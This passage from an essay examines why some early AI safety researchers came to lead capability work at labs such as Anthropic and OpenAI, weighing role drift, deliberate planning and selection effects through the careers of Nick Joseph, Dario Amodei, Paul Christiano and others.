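Few of these people changed jobs alone. Jared Kaplan was an old friend of Dario Amodei and helped recruit Sam McCandlish. Daniela Amodei had introduced Dario, her brother, to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and her former boss at Stripe. One of Anthropic's co-founders recalled that another wanted "to get Tom to come back". Joseph joined Anthropic partly because he agreed with the leaders he had worked for. He thinks five people who trust each other achieve far more than five working separately.

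This kind of trust makes it easier to take on whatever the group needs, but it also makes it harder to tell the group it is wrong. Joseph said if he thought some of Anthropic's work was bad for the world, he would write a document and send it to the person responsible. He would not refuse the work, because "someone else will just do it".

That was less true when he started. He guessed that only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, and thousands by 2024, and he said he probably had far more potential for impact then. If so, he was also much harder to replace, and his work on efficiency made more difference to how quickly Anthropic caught up.

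Money came later for most of them, so it better explains why people stay than why they moved. Anthropic's shares were worth little when Joseph chose to speed up its training code. At OpenAI, shares could also discourage people from criticising the company after they left. In May 2024, Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022 and resigned that April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. Anthropic had also put promises not to criticise it into some severance agreements, and stopped doing so that year.

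Such agreements limit what anyone can know about these careers, since a researcher who left because his safety job had turned into something else may have been unable to say so.

### People who left, and people who stayed in safety

The same pressures affected people who didn't become capability leaders. Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team as its methods were becoming good enough to sell. He could probably have led the product work, but he left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center to work on theory. That year he told Filan that he expected humanity to lose 10% to 20% of its potential to a failure of alignment, on average across possible futures. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

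Christiano continued to influence laboratories after he stopped working for one. In late 2022 he and Dario Amodei discussed whether companies should stop scaling at a fixed point until they had solved certain safety problems. They decided that several thresholds, with tests and stricter precautions at each, would be better. They also thought other companies would be more likely to adopt the idea if it came from outside Anthropic, so Christiano developed it, which he could do partly because he no longer worked for a laboratory. Anthropic published its own version within a month or two of his announcement.

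Geoffrey Irving's career has moved both toward capabilities work and back toward safety. He started OpenAI's work on human feedback for language, argued for scaling and contributed to Gopher at DeepMind, and then moved to Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2021, he might have looked like a safety researcher who had switched to capabilities.

Chris Olah has stayed in interpretability at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He had a subject of his own, and he could judge a result by whether it explained something about a network, regardless of the network's test scores. For years he could also work on fairly small models. Christiano's theoretical work needed even less compute. Having such subjects may have kept both men from being drawn into the largest training runs, but they may equally have chosen them because they already knew what they wanted to do.

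Leike kept working on alignment even though his research depended on large models. When he lost the argument over compute, he changed employers, which is much easier for someone famous.

Some people have joined a lab to work on safety after it became a large business. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk for Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in 2025 to help shape Claude's character. Looking back on his old job, he was proud that his team had wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that even readers who distrusted its staff could follow it and point out mistakes. That standard will be harder to meet inside a company with trade secrets. Claude's character is also part of what customers pay for, so his new work is open to the same question as RLHF.

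Labs can also move people towards safety, as Anthropic did with more than 100 technical staff in late 2026. Joseph's claim that the same engineers can do both jobs helps explain how Anthropic moved them so quickly. For the same reason, it could move them back just as quickly once it resumes its next big training run.

### Drift, a plan or selection?

Role drift, a deliberate plan and the selection of famous cases each lead one to expect different evidence.

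| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Fits | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Small steps with practical reasons, and no earlier wish for the final job | Nick Joseph; probably Tom Brown | Dario Amodei |
| Plan | A written intention from before the move, and restraint once the danger grows | Dario Amodei | Joseph; Christiano |
| Selection | Few members of an early safety group ever lead capability work | The Superalignment team's researchers | The authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |

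Joseph is the clearest case of drift. He spent years trying to get a safety job, held one for eight months, and moved into efficiency work because a new company needed it. But he knew when he joined Anthropic that it intended to train large models, and he has thought about his position since, so he did not drift in the ordinary sense of never questioning what he was doing. He told Wiblin that anyone considering capability work should ask the company how it leads to a better outcome, talk to safety researchers inside and outside the company, and keep reconsidering.

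His own test is to imagine that Anthropic disappeared. He doubts that the other companies would slow down or become more careful, so he concludes that Anthropic is probably doing no great harm by competing. But in a race between several companies, the rest would carry on without any one of them, so almost all of them would pass this test, including those he considers reckless.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had argued on the same podcast against taking any job that advances the most capable models, would not accept the test. He also rejected taking such a job to gain skills for later safety work. Joseph agreed with him on that point, reasoning that the field was growing too fast to spend a year preparing. This rules out one common excuse for drifting into capability work, though Joseph had already been doing that work for three years.

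A deliberate plan better explains Dario Amodei's career. He was already thinking about scaling and safety together in "The Big Blob of Compute", before GPT-2, and later founded a company on the same idea. His 2026 call for a slowdown is also consistent with a plan to build powerful AI carefully. Publishing the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper fits that plan much less well, since both made it harder for a careful developer to keep a lead.

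The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different people. Amodei could have had a plan that required large models, while Joseph, who had no such plan, filled a job that it created. Lab leaders who believe that safety depends on scale can hire people for their concern about AI and give them work that the leaders sincerely describe as helping to make AI safe. They don't need to persuade each researcher to give up safety for capabilities.

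Safety researchers who become capability leaders could seem more common than they are because the public is more likely to hear about them. If 10 of 100 safety researchers go on to lead capability work, and the public hears about 5 of them but only 3 of the other 90, then 5 of the 8 well-known researchers are capability leaders, although only a tenth of the whole group changed direction.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the Superalignment team's main paper, had twelve authors, and at least four of them stayed in safety for a year or more after the team broke up. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner went on to alignment research at Anthropic, where Kirchner co-wrote the August 2026 study of automated safety research. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao were still publishing safety research at OpenAI in 2025. The best-known exceptions left to start their own organizations. Sutskever runs a company that says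 it will build superintelligence safely, and Leopold Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund.

But by the time OpenAI formed this team, safety had become a profession, with many more jobs than in 2016. Sutskever had also been chief scientist while OpenAI built the GPT models, so he came to the team from capability work. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, and two of them moved in the opposite direction, from safety to capabilities. That is too large a share to explain by fame alone. When they entered the field, it was so small that someone who understood large models and worried about them could end up in charge of building the next one.
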